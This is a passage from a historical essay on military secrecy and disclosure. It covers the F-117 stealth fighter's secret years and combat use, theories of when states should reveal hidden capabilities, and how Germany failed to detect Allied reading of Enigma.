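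Secrecy may have made such an accident more likely by pushing flights later into the night and preventing pilots from gaining experience in daylight. But the Air Force intended the F-117 to attack at night, so its pilots would have needed to train in the dark even without the secrecy. Another F-117 pilot died in a crash in New Mexico in May 1995, years after the Air Force had made the aircraft public. Investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but Aviation Week's *F-117 crash report assumes pilot disorientation* says they suspected the same problem. The F-117 also had one of the best safety records in the Air Force over its first nine years of flying, with three accidents, including one before Lockheed had handed the aircraft over. The reports support the view that a schedule shaped partly by secrecy tired the pilots, but they do not show that secrecy caused their deaths.

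The first crash also led to a large effort to protect the secret. Armed guards surrounded the site and kept even firefighters out. A team dug up and sifted the soil for a thousand feet beyond the last recognisable piece of wreckage. To mislead later searchers, the Air Force broke up the remains of an F-101 fighter that had crashed more than twenty years earlier and scattered the pieces around the hillside. The day after the guards left, a television crew filled three bags with debris and showed it on the evening news, with no easy way of telling whether it came from a secret aircraft or the decoy.

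The crashes helped journalists work out what the unit was flying, but the Pentagon admitted nothing for another year after Stewart's death.

### Grenada, Lebanon and Libya

The Air Force first ordered only twenty F-117s, for surprise attacks on targets such as terrorist training camps or important sites behind enemy lines. Congress and the Pentagon later raised the number to about sixty. The aircraft might have done the job it was built for on several occasions in the 1980s.

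Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled plans to use the F-117 in the 1983 invasion of Grenada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The decision was probably easy. The invasion began on 25 October, one day before the Air Force declared the unit operational, with ten aircraft. Grenada's defenders relied mainly on anti-aircraft guns, so an aircraft designed to evade radar would have added little.

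In some popular accounts, Weinberger also called off an F-117 strike in Lebanon at the last moment that autumn. The strike would have answered the bombing of the US Marine barracks in Beirut, which killed 241 American servicemen. This story is unconfirmed. Neither Mahnken nor the magazine's history of the aircraft mentions the plan, although both describe other occasions when the F-117 nearly went into action. The Beirut bombing came two days before the invasion of Grenada, so later accounts may have confused two alerts in the same week.

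The decision not to use the F-117 against Libya is better documented. In April 1986 a bomb exploded in a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, and President Reagan ordered air attacks on Libya in response. The Air Force nearly sent the F-117, but Weinberger was reluctant to reveal that it existed. Mahnken takes this from the memoirs of Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the aircraft. Richelson (2013), who published a large collection of declassified documents on stealth, gives the same explanation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Weinberger thought it was too soon to let the Soviet Union know about the aircraft.

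The raid went ahead on the night of 14 April with F-111 bombers based in England and navy aircraft from carriers in the Mediterranean. One F-111 did not return, and both crew members died. Some bombs missed their targets and hit a residential area of Tripoli, killing civilians and damaging the French embassy.

Those losses don't reliably measure what the United States gave up by leaving the F-117 behind. It had only about 25 of the aircraft in mid-1986, and each normally carried two bombs, so they could have taken over only part of the raid. They might have attacked the best-defended targets with less risk to their crews, but they might also have missed, as one later did in Panama. Sending them would have required either an extremely long flight from Nevada or a stop at a foreign base, where people could have seen them.

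Weinberger also had to consider what the Soviets could learn. Libya's air defences were largely Soviet-built, so an attack would have given Soviet specialists evidence of how their radars performed against stealth. If an F-117 had crashed there, they might have obtained the wreckage. The United States wanted the aircraft above all for a possible war with the Soviet Union, where the stakes would have been far higher than in Libya. In Axelrod and Iliev's model, the prospect of higher stakes later is a reason to wait.

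The decision protected the official secret for only 31 more months. The first crash came three months after the raid, and press reports that stealth aircraft were ready for combat soon followed. Weinberger could not have known this in April 1986. The decision also kept some information secret even after the later announcement, because the Soviets learned much less from a photograph and a short statement than they would have from an attack on Soviet-made radars.

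### Panama, December 1989

On the evening of 19 December 1989, eight F-117s left Tonopah for Panama, about 3,000 miles away, to take part in the American invasion. Two were to drop bombs near the barracks at Rio Hato, where Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, had stationed some of his best troops. Four were to support an attempt to capture Noriega, and two were spares. Commanders called off those four when intelligence indicated that he was not at any of the expected places, according to The Aviationist's *Nighthawks over Panama* (2026).

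Each of the two pilots was to drop a single 2,000-pound bomb on open ground near the barracks, to stun the soldiers inside just before American Rangers parachuted in. The plan changed at the last minute. After some confused communication, the first pilot dropped his bomb where the second had been due to drop his. The second pilot thought the original plan was back on, and his bomb missed by 325 yards.

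At first, the Air Force reported "direct hits" to Washington, apparently without checking the results. The Los Angeles Times article *1st Combat for Stealth Fighter*, published within days of the attack, quoted a Pentagon official who said the aircraft had delivered their bombs with pinpoint accuracy. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered an investigation when he saw photographs of the craters. The official history of the F-117's wing, excerpted on the Pentagon website GulfLINK (1996), nevertheless described the bombing as "pinpoint".

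The bombs seem to have had some of the intended effect. Some soldiers ran about in their underwear or threw down their weapons. Others were already awake and defending the airfield, perhaps because someone had warned them. The general who had asked for the F-117s was pleased with the result.

None of this showed whether stealth worked. The wing's history states that the operation did not test stealth because Panama had no radar defence network. The Aviationist writes that the F-117 had proved itself against an integrated air defence system, in which radars, missiles and fighters work together. The wing's account is more convincing, since the wing had good reason to claim a success for stealth if it could.

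The attack did test the crews' ability to fly a long way, refuel in the air and bomb at an exact time. The main failure was a misunderstanding between two pilots from the same unit, and the accounts do not establish that the unit's years of training apart from everyone else caused it.

### The Gulf War and the value of the secret

When the war against Iraq began in January 1991, nobody had flown an F-117 against a working radar network in combat. Whitley now commanded the wing, and on the first night he heard more than one person say they hoped stealth would work. Over the next 43 days, his crews flew about 1,300 missions, many against the most heavily defended targets in Baghdad. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they dropped more than 2,000 tons of bombs and that no F-117 was lost or damaged.

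A run that long is unlikely to have been luck. The chance of losing an aircraft was probably below 1 in 400 per mission, since at that rate the wing would have flown 1,300 missions without a loss only about 4 per cent of the time. Other American and allied aircraft deserve some of the credit, because they attacked Iraq's radars and missile sites throughout the war.

Richelson notes that the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that between 41 and 60 per cent of the F-117's bombs hit their targets. The Defense Department had claimed 80 per cent. The auditors still called the bombing highly effective.

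Iraq had known for 26 months that the F-117 existed, so the aircraft's success in 1991 did not depend on complete surprise. The five years of secrecy before 1988 may still have helped, if an earlier announcement would have given Iraq, or the countries that sold it radars and missiles, enough time to prepare.

This seems doubtful. According to the 1985 American estimate, even the Soviet Union would need at least ten years to adapt its defences. Iraq had far fewer engineers and much less money, and it bought its most important air defence equipment abroad. If the Pentagon had unveiled the F-117 when it became operational in 1983, Iraq would have had a little over seven years' notice, still less than the Soviets were expected to need.

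The unit could also have practised without secrecy. Its aircraft became much more dependable after 1983, and by 1990, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews were 48 per cent more likely to complete a mission successfully and to bomb with the required accuracy. An openly acknowledged unit could have made the same improvements while flying in daylight and training with other forces from the beginning.

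Hiding the F-117's details may have mattered more than hiding its existence. After November 1988, the Air Force continued to conceal how the aircraft performed. When it let the public see the F-117 up close in April 1990, officials would not say which weapons the aircraft carried and revealed little about how it flew its missions. Iraq therefore knew what the F-117 looked like but not how close it could get to a particular radar before the operators noticed it.

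An F-117 was shot down over Serbia in 1999. American officers told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictions on the aircraft's routes had made it too predictable, and that spies in Italy had reported when aircraft took off. A missile battery that was not on the Americans' maps then fired while the F-117's bomb doors were briefly open, which made it visible to radar. These officers had a reason to play down any weakness in stealth itself. But if they were right, the Serbs benefited less from knowing that the aircraft existed than from predicting where and when it would fly.

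Iraq had no comparable chance to learn in 1991, because the F-117 had fought only once, against a country without a radar network. If the aircraft had joined the 1986 raid on Libya, foreign specialists would have had almost five years to study how it performed against real defences. Keeping it out of that raid may have protected the crews over Baghdad more than hiding its existence did, although nobody can know what the Libyans would have seen or whether Iraq would have found out.

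## Why a hidden weapon cannot deter

The Air Force kept the F-117 secret so that it would surprise the Soviet Union if war came. A weapon can also help prevent a war, but only if the other side knows about it. Deterrence means convincing a rival not to attack because an attack would fail or bring losses that outweigh the gains. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger, the American strategist and diplomat, who described deterrence as the product of a country's military capability, its will to use it, and the rival's belief in both. If the rival's belief is zero, there is no deterrence, however strong the country is.

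In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks it, but has not yet told anyone. The machine would work just as well if everyone knew about it, so keeping it secret is a mistake. According to Mahnken, the real Soviet Union similarly failed for some time to disclose Perimetr, a system for retaliating after a nuclear attack. The owner of a clandestine capability has a harder choice, because announcing the capability may destroy it.

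Suppose a government values a disputed territory at 100 and expects a war over it to cost 50. If it thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain 10 by fighting. But its rival has a secret weapon that cuts the real chance to 40 per cent. If the government knew this, it would expect to lose 10 and would leave the territory alone. Because it doesn't know, it attacks. If the rival had revealed the weapon early, however, the government might have found a partial countermeasure that raised its chance to 55 per cent, and it would again have expected to gain by fighting.

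The owner could announce the weapon without proving that it works, but rivals have good reason to doubt the claim. At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force flew its few M-4 bombers past in a way that made the fleet look much larger than it was. A demonstration is more convincing, but it gives the rival's engineers something to study.

### Influence against countermeasures

Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy. Green and Long argued in a 2020 article that this conclusion needed qualifying for long peacetime competitions. A government in a crisis may need its secret weapon within days, so it has a strong reason to keep it secret. Over decades of peace, it also tries to influence rival leaders, allies and uncommitted countries. In Holmes's summary of the argument, people tend to side with the likely winner, so looking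 strong may be worth losing some military advantage.

Revealing a capability therefore brings influence but invites countermeasures. Green and Long expect states to reveal a capability more readily when they can duplicate it, so that losing it would not leave a gap, and when it is uncertain whether the rival can respond.

In an earlier article, Green and Long gave an example of each extreme. One was CANOPY WING, a programme that, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Americans had strong reason to hide it, because it had no obvious substitute and the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily.

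After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, in 1983, the Reagan administration released recordings of Soviet air defence radio conversations to show that Moscow was lying about the attack. The recordings revealed that the Americans could intercept these conversations, but the United States had other ways of collecting intelligence. The Soviets would also have had to spend a great deal to change their procedures and encryption, and their air defence forces were powerful enough to resist a major overhaul. The release embarrassed the Soviet Union at once, as intended, but deterrence is harder to observe because nobody can see an attack that a government decided not to make.

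The 2020 article applies the theory to the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s both conditions favoured secrecy, because the Americans could not easily replace this advantage and the Soviets could respond. As the technology changed, leaders on both sides had to reconsider what to reveal. Longer-range missiles let the Soviets pull their submarines back to protected waters nearer home, known as bastions, where surface ships and land-based aircraft and missiles could guard them.

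The retreat suggests that Soviet leaders took Western submarine hunting seriously. But Holmes notes that it also suited their long-standing preference for defence, so it doesn't prove that an American signal persuaded them.

### Letting the Soviets know that stealth worked

Deception can let a weapon's owner put off the choice between revealing it and hiding it. The owner reveals what the weapon does but hides how it works. Green and Long's example is American stealth in the 1980s, which includes some evidence about both the American and Soviet sides.

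French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, documents that revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The Americans could then work out what the Soviets wanted to know and prepare false answers. In 1986 an American air force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was looking for information on stealth. One of the main designers of the deception later wrote, citing unclassified sources, that the Pentagon had planted misleading information about stealth aircraft.

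Two years later, the CIA concluded that what the Soviets knew about American stealth had helped them anticipate future threats and possibly direct their research, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Green and Long infer that the Soviets had learned stealth was real but did not know enough to defeat it.

The CIA's conclusion is good evidence that the Soviets knew about stealth, but they could have learned of it elsewhere. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, writes that they had known since 1975 from American trade magazines. The lack of a countermeasure by 1988 is also weak evidence that the deception worked, because the CIA thought the Soviets needed about a decade to develop any new system. Green and Long claim only that the partial disclosure may have strengthened deterrence.

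Published guesses could confuse Soviet analysts even without planted information. Westwick found estimates of the B-2 bomber's radar cross-section that ranged from 0.000001 to 5 square metres. A radar's detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the target's cross-section, so the highest and lowest estimates implied ranges that differed by a factor of about 47. If a radar could detect the bomber at 200 miles under the highest estimate, it could detect it at only about four miles under the lowest. An analyst who read all the estimates would know that the Americans had something important, but not how to plan a defence against it.

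### Copies and appearances

*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes a reply by Green and Long, discusses the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries. A rival that learns about a capability may copy it as well as counter it, and so may countries that the owner was not trying to deter. The British worried about this with Window, which the Germans could easily have made themselves. This risk, which is greater when a capability is easier to copy, can be added to Green and Long's argument as another drawback of revealing one.

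Revealing the F-117 probably carried little risk that the Soviet Union would copy it. A Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had openly published one of the main theories behind the aircraft in Russian, and the American designers used a translation. Yet the CIA was certain that the Soviet Union had no stealth programme in the 1970s. Westwick argues that much of the difficulty was in manufacturing, because builders had to shape the aircraft's surfaces with unprecedented precision and use radar-absorbing materials that were hard to work with.

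Holmes found Green and Long's case for selective disclosure compelling but wanted them to say more about its use today, when China and Russia are building new missile submarines. A government that reveals a weapon also can't be sure that observers will judge it correctly. Holmes noted that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones during the Cold War, even though the American ships were better, because the Soviet ships carried their missiles and guns on deck while the American ships stored their missiles inside the hull.

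### When to reveal

Mahnken suggests five things for leaders to consider before they reveal a capability:

- how much the rival thinks it would change the military balance
- how the rival's own bureaucracy would respond
- how quickly the rival could counter it
- how much effort this would take
- how soon the owner could follow it with something new

His criteria go further than Green and Long's, because he recognizes that an owner may want its rival to respond. If the rival can counter a weapon only slowly and at great expense, revealing it may lead the rival to waste money. An owner that has often revealed previously hidden weapons may also gain a reputation for having more, which could make rivals cautious about secrets they cannot identify.

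Owners can misuse this by pretending that a weapon works when it does not. In 1983 and 1984 the United States tested a missile interceptor. Planners intended to blow up the target if the interceptor narrowly missed, so that Soviet observers would think it had scored a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. The Defense Department ended the deception, partly because Soviet belief in American technology made genuine disclosures persuasive, and being caught would have damaged that belief.

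Mahnken thinks disclosure works better in peacetime than in a crisis, when confusion is greater and a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic about crises. Their 2024 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, uses a mathematical model of an aggressor and a defender who are each unsure how strong and determined the other is. They chose a model because states hide or exaggerate their power, which makes the historical record uneven.

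The study concludes that a state might sensibly reveal a secret capability during a crisis in three situations. If the state is much stronger than its rival realises, it can reveal a new weapon instead of sending forces. If the two sides are about equal and the rival is taking reckless risks, revealing a weapon may make the rival reconsider. And if the state's weapons have performed badly in another war, it may reveal new ones to compensate, as the study predicts Russia will do after its losses in Ukraine.

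One of the study's main examples is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Under the first argument, the United States should reveal a secret weapon only if it is confident of having the advantage, alone or with allies. Under the second, it could reveal one when the two sides are evenly matched, if it judges that Chinese leaders are gambling because they fear a loss. In both cases, Chinese intelligence would have to notice and believe the disclosure, so the study recommends combining it with diplomacy.

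The second situation is the least convincing, because it relies on a leader who has been ignoring the odds to respond sensibly to new information about them. The third is weak because a state that has just done badly in a war has an obvious reason to exaggerate its new weapons, and its rivals know this. In a crisis, the rival has little time to build a countermeasure before the dispute is over, an advantage that Mahnken's argument leaves out. But Jensen and colleagues also warn that disclosure could escalate a crisis, and the owner would still face countermeasures afterwards.

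### Stealth and the Soviet budget

The Soviet Union was an attractive target for a disclosure meant to make a rival waste money. It spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons until the early 1960s, and air defence later took about 15 per cent of its military budget, roughly as much as its navy. In 1987 Weinberger predicted that stealth would make much of the Soviet air defence system obsolete. American strategists hoped that Soviet leaders would then divert money from offensive weapons to new defences.

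Something similar had happened earlier, when the Soviets launched two expensive programmes, the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile, in response to American plans for fast, high-flying aircraft, most of which never entered service. Neither was well suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the Americans actually used.

Mahnken, citing a book by Westwick, writes that after the F-117's deployment the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year to buy new radars, missiles and interceptors. He does not say when the growth began or ended, or whether the figure is adjusted for inflation.

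If the increase began soon after deployment, it began about five years before the F-117 was unveiled, so the unveiling could not have started it. The Soviets could have been reacting to the announcement of stealth technology in 1980 or to the press. *Stealth in the Nick of Time*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1986, already described their reaction as "frantic". Knowledge of stealth in general may therefore have affected Soviet spending before the F-117 was unveiled.

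Soviet spending was also rising for other reasons. The CIA (1981) estimated that total Soviet defence spending had grown by about 4 per cent a year, after inflation, for 15 years. A government pamphlet attached to a memorandum in *Unclassified Statement on Soviet Strategic Defense* (Gershwin, 1986) described 25 years of growth in Soviet defences against nuclear attack. The pamphlet was meant to win support for American missile defence, so the government had a reason to make the Soviet effort look large, but much of the build-up clearly came before stealth.

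An increase of 8 per cent would still have been about twice the usual rate. The B-1, a bomber the United States developed openly, could explain some of the difference. It flew low to avoid radar, and American planners expected it to make the Soviets buy interceptors and missiles that could hit low-flying aircraft. The Soviets would have wanted much of this equipment even if nobody had invented stealth.

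For a rough estimate of the extra cost, suppose air defence began at 15 per cent of the military budget and grew by 8 per cent a year instead of 4. After five years, the extra annual spending would equal nearly 4 per cent of the original military budget. That is a real burden for a weak economy, but too small to support a claim that stealth bankrupted the Soviet Union. Some of the money would also have been useful, since better defences could still shoot down ordinary bombers.

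The Federation of American Scientists' *The Stealth Bomber* (1988) considered the argument that air defence spending in response to the B-2 would hold back Soviet offensive forces, and did not find it compelling. Mahnken has since counted revealing the F-117 and B-2 as a success against the Soviet Union. If he means the official unveilings of November 1988, they had only about three years to take effect before the country collapsed, much less time than the Soviets would have needed to build a new air defence system.

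### Why Britain could not use Ultra as a threat

Britain had almost nothing to gain by revealing Ultra to Germany. The two countries were already at war, so revealing it could not have deterred the war. It might have persuaded the Germans to call off a particular attack, but Britain usually benefited more by letting them go ahead with a plan it had already read. To prove that it could read German messages, Britain would have had to disclose what some of them said, which would have prompted the Germans to change their ciphers.

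Mahnken lists codebreaking among the capabilities that states have protected most heavily, because a rival can counter it quickly. The table applies his five criteria to stealth and Ultra.

| Question for the owner | Stealth in the 1980s | Ultra during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Would the rival think it important? | Yes, because it threatened an enormous investment in radar | Yes, because it exposed plans and supplies |
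| How would the rival's organisations respond? | Air defence forces could ask for more money | Cipher staff would have to give up their trust in Enigma |
| How quickly could the rival counter it? | In ten years or more | Possibly within months |
| How much effort would this take? | New radars and missiles across a vast country | New cipher equipment and stricter procedures |
| Could the owner follow it with something new? | Yes, the B-2 was already in development | Perhaps, but with no guarantee of breaking the new cipher |

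Britain could not read U-boat messages for ten months in 1942 because the Germans had changed one network, without knowing that the British were reading it. If Britain had revealed Ultra, the Germans would probably have changed every important network.

Britain could still gain influence from Ultra by sharing it with the United States, an ally with no reason to warn Germany. For example, American commanders in Europe had to accept largely British rules in order to receive it.

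## What rivals noticed and how they explained it

Germany could probably have shut off most of Ultra within months if its cipher experts had concluded that the Allies were reading Enigma. They had good reasons to suspect it. Early in the war they found decrypts of their own messages among captured Polish papers. Later, Allied forces kept appearing at remote places where U-boats had arranged to meet, and an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading U-boat orders. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a comparison of German and Allied codebreaking, describes a series of internal investigations that all certified the ciphers as secure.

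| Date | What prompted the inquiry | What the Germans concluded | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–40 | Decrypts among Polish papers | The Poles had probably exploited careless use | Procedure for message settings; more plugboard connections |
| October 1941 | A British submarine at a U-boat meeting place | No problem with the ciphers | Nothing known |
| Early 1943 | Allied interest in a quiet refuelling area | Enigma was unbreakable | Head of naval communications |
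| August 1943 | An agent's warning and disturbed meetings | Very unlikely that the Allies were reading messages | Stricter settings for some messages |
| March 1944 | Tankers lost in the Indian Ocean | Direction-finding could explain the losses | Emergency settings for every U-boat at sea |

### The Polish papers

Poland's codebreakers destroyed their records and escaped before Warsaw fell in September 1939, but the Germans still captured documents that alarmed them. According to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an internal NSA history named after the Polish project, the documents contained decrypts of German messages and showed that the Polish codebreaking office had paid two mathematics students unusually high salaries.

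A Captain Kempe, of the German army's codebreaking service, kept the documents to himself because he and Wilhelm Fenner, a senior codebreaker at the armed forces high command, were on bad terms. Kempe told Fenner only that someone had clearly broken Enigma. Fenner never saw the evidence, and even after the war he would not accept as fact that the Poles had succeeded.

German experts found the right weakness. At the start of each message, the operator chose a setting for the rotors and sent it enciphered twice, and the repetition gave a codebreaker a pattern to work on. The experts thought that exploiting this pattern would take either a special machine or a very long job on Hollerith punched-card sorting equipment. They doubted that the Poles had managed anything so ambitious, but the Poles had built such a machine.

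In 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and raised the number of plugboard connections from six pairs of letters to ten. This removed the weakness that the Poles had used, but the British could still break the cipher because they had designed their Bombes to work from a guessed phrase in the message.

The question came up again in 1943, when General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's head of communications, ordered new interrogations of Polish prisoners. Two officers in a camp at Hamburg said that Poland had read Enigma for several years before the war. They had been too senior to know how the young mathematicians did it, and they could not date the German change that ended their success. One German codebreaker later recalled that the officers talked willingly, but another recalled that they refused to talk. The Germans concluded that the Poles had read some messages years earlier and that nobody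 was reading Enigma any longer.

### Trouble at sea

The German navy was less interested in old Polish successes than in its own losses. After the *Bismarck* sank, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents, according to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book. In August 1941 the British captured a U-boat, and a month later a British submarine appeared in a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats had arranged to meet. The navy reviewed its cipher security in October. The historian Timothy Mulligan studied that review in a 1985 article, and a bibliography from the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies gives the navy's conclusion as "no problems".

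Early in 1943 Dönitz saw signs that the Allies suspected U-boats were in a refuelling area, though none there had used its radio for several days. Direction-finding could hardly explain this, since it works only when a U-boat transmits. According to Weapons and Warfare, Dönitz soon replaced his head of naval communications, partly for other reasons, with that officer's chief of staff, Ludwig Stummel. Stummel assured him that repeated investigations had shown Enigma to be unbreakable. By June Dönitz was telling the Japanese ambassador that a new Allied direction-finding system was responsible for U-boat losses.

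That August, German military intelligence passed on a much more specific warning. An agent in the US Navy Department, whom it considered its best source in Washington, reported that the Americans were currently reading operational orders to U-boats. The timing should have made the report more believable because, according to Meyer, Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat meeting between 3 and 11 August. The naval staff's war diary still called the claim "very improbable", but recorded that the navy was making another careful check.

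The most serious alarm came in March 1944. *German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, a history by the US Navy's codebreakers, describes it using the messages they were reading at the time. The Allies had sunk the tanker *Charlotte Schliemann* in the Indian Ocean in February. On 12 March the commander of U-532 watched a second tanker, the *Brake*, sink before he had finished taking on supplies from it. He radioed that someone had presumably been betraying the refuelling meetings systematically. The same evening another U-boat surfaced south of Cape Town and found only a large oil slick where it was due to meet a cargo submarine.

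Within two days, headquarters was sending emergency settings based on the names of crew members, whom it identified by service number. Only commanders with those men aboard could work out the setting. Over the next four weeks the navy sent eight such messages, until every U-boat at sea had new instructions for setting its Enigma.

Meanwhile, an American officer's mistake nearly gave the Germans better evidence. He copied an estimate of the submarine U-843's position on 30 March from a report based on decrypts. German codebreakers read the Allied message that contained it. German headquarters asked the submarine's commander where he had been that day and whether any enemy had seen him. His answer showed that the estimate was very accurate and that no sighting could explain it. But he had sent a radio message on 24 March, and a good direction-finding fix on that signal might have produced the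 same estimate.

The navy's full investigation of the tanker losses reached a similar conclusion. It suggested that the Allies could have found the ships by locating their transmissions and studying the pattern of traffic. German radio staff had also noticed that their receivers gave off radiation.

### Why the explanations held

Headquarters repeatedly told U-boat crews that Allied radar was causing their losses, and promised them countermeasures. Allied radar really was improving, and aircraft patrolled so much of the Atlantic that a U-boat might well meet one by chance. The alarm of March 1944 was worse because there were few patrols in the southern Indian Ocean, which made a chance encounter a less plausible explanation.

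Allied attacks were also irregular. American analysts counted 48 major U-boat meetings between September 1943 and March 1944, and the U-boats reported Allied forces at 21 of them. An investigator who believed that the enemy was reading every message would have had to explain why the other 27 went undisturbed. One reason was that the Allies often read messages too late to attack, which helped to protect their source. During the rescue of a damaged U-boat's crew off Brazil in August 1943, they took eight days to read one proposal for a meeting.

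German experts also trusted Enigma because it had so many possible settings. Ratcliff (2003), in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, notes that the manufacturer was already advertising some 15 million million possible substitutions in the 1920s, and blames the Germans for neglecting the practical mathematics of cipher machines. Miller, who calculates the number of possible settings in an NSA paper, also attributes German confidence to the enormous size of that number.

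Simple arithmetic shows where this reasoning failed. An operator who chose three rotors from a set of five could arrange them in 60 ways. Each arrangement had 26 × 26 × 26, or 17,576, starting positions, which made about a million combinations. Ten plugboard cables could pair up letters in about 150 trillion ways. Multiplying these figures gives more than 10^20 settings, even without counting the rotors' further adjustments. An attacker who tested a million settings a second would need about five million years to try them all.

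A Bombe let the codebreakers check about a million rotor positions without trying the plugboard's 150 million million arrangements one by one. They guessed a phrase that the message probably contained and lined it up with the enciphered text. At each rotor position, the machine started with one possible plugboard connection between a pair of letters and traced the other connections that would follow from it. If a letter would have to be connected to two different letters, the starting connection was wrong. When every possible partner for the first letter in the pair led to a contradiction, the codebreakers could rule out that rotor position.

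The Germans had good reason to trust Enigma. *German Naval Ciphers* (1944), an American codebreaking manual, still described it as highly secure if operators used it properly. German studies had found that an attacker would need about 30 messages enciphered with the same setting, and that the plugboard would withstand every attack the Germans knew. But they wrongly assumed that no other attacks were possible.

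They also believed that any attack on the machine would need a lot of punched-card equipment, which gave them something to look for. An Allied prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans were working together with a very large "park" of Hollerith machines, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. According to Meyer, nobody followed up the prisoner's report.

Germany's divided organisation made such clues easier to miss. The army's codebreaking office did not set up a department to examine the security of German ciphers until 1941, and it added a separate one for cipher machines in November 1942. In the navy, the same service ran the ciphers and judged whether they were secure, according to *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G. *German Cryptologic Effort*, another American history, reports that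 jealousy between departments hampered a reform in the last months of the war. Nobody outside these services had both the authority and the evidence to challenge them.

The Allies had specialist teams that attacked their own side's ciphers to look for faults, but they still made the same error. German naval codebreakers read the British cipher used to control Atlantic convoys, and between 1940 and 1943 decrypts gave them the locations of up to 60 per cent of the convoys in the North Atlantic. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* reports that the Allies did not prove this cipher was compromised until May 1943 and replaced it on 10 June. They took this long even though they were reading Enigma messages for much of that time. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* describes another case, in which the British decided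 to give their army in North Africa improved cipher machines, then discovered that Bletchley Park was using dozens of the scarce machines for its own work.

Historians disagree about how much the Germans suspected by the end of the war. Ratcliff stresses their unshaken faith in Enigma, while Meyer believes that by 1944 they acted and spoke as if they knew the Allies were reading it. The Germans forbade users to send secret information or operational orders by Enigma. Both accounts can be largely right, because the Germans suspected that the Allies had obtained the keys from traitors or boarding parties but did not think the Allies could work them out for themselves.

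The Germans therefore tried to prevent theft. They spread their messages over more keys, so that a single captured list would reveal less, and let only officers know certain settings. They also still fully trusted their teleprinter cipher, which the Allies were reading too. A stronger Enigma reflector that users could rewire might have caused the codebreakers serious trouble, but the army found it too much bother, the navy mentioned it in messages without using it, and the air force used it incorrectly.

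### The fourth rotor

A German precaution could do great harm to the Allies even if it was aimed at the wrong danger. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats a four-rotor Enigma, four months after its review had found nothing wrong with the ciphers. It probably wanted fewer Germans to be able to read U-boat messages. It had already begun to separate these messages from other naval traffic, and U-boats stopped using the main naval cipher after 5 October 1941, according to Weapons and Warfare. Dönitz's worries about leaks may have strengthened the case for the fourth rotor, but the navy added it without having discovered Ultra.

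Bletchley Park had already worked out the new rotor's wiring, thanks to an operator's mistake in December 1941, but its Bombes were too slow. The fourth rotor had 26 possible positions, so a Bombe built for three rotors had 26 times as much work to do. A search that had taken 20 minutes would now take nearly nine hours, and a full solution could require hundreds of searches.

The codebreakers regained access to U-boat messages because the new machine worked like a three-rotor Enigma when its fourth rotor was in one particular position, and U-boats used it that way for short weather reports. In October 1942 British sailors recovered the codebook for these reports from the sinking U-boat U-559, and two of them drowned. Bletchley Park could now guess what a weather report contained and find the settings of the three ordinary rotors. To read the day's other messages, it then only had to try the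 26 positions of the fourth rotor. It began reading U-boat messages again in December.

German submarines sank about 1,160 ships in 1942, compared with about 430 in 1941, but the loss of Ultra explains only part of the increase. The United States had entered the war in December 1941, and for the first half of 1942 U-boats found many ships sailing alone along the American coast. Decrypts could have done little to protect those ships, because the U-boats hunting them needed few radioed orders and the Americans had not yet organised convoys there. Rohwer's figures suggest that the loss of Ultra mattered more once the U-boats returned to the convoy routes in the second half of the year, but any total for ships lost because of the fourth rotor would be unreliable.

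### What Moscow learned about Ultra

Britain hid Ultra from Germany but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union, its ally from June 1941. John Cairncross, a British civil servant spying for Moscow, worked at Bletchley Park from 1942 to 1943 and smuggled decrypts to his Soviet contact in London. The decrypts included information about German preparations for the attack at Kursk in July 1943 and the airfields the German air force was using.

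Cairncross later claimed to have played an important part in the Soviet victory there. His material was probably valuable because it came straight from German messages, but the Soviets also had information from other spies, prisoners and reconnaissance. Britain was also officially sending Moscow selected warnings drawn from Ultra, with the source disguised.

Other Soviet agents saw Ultra without working at Bletchley Park. Anthony Blunt had access to decrypts in MI5, the British security service, and passed on material from Leo Long, who worked in military intelligence. Kim Philby, in the Secret Intelligence Service, handled decrypts of messages from German spies. Britain had given all three access because their jobs required it, so they did not have to infer the codebreaking from suspicious sinkings or lost convoys.

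The leak did not end Ultra, because Moscow had good reason to want the Allies to keep reading German messages. But it was still dangerous. Times Higher Education reports that the Germans may have read up to 70 per cent of the Soviet air force's messages, so a careless Soviet signal naming the source of some information could have reached Berlin. Britain had carefully limited what it told Moscow, but because of the spies, it could not control how the Soviets protected the secret.

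### Knowing about stealth and being able to counter it

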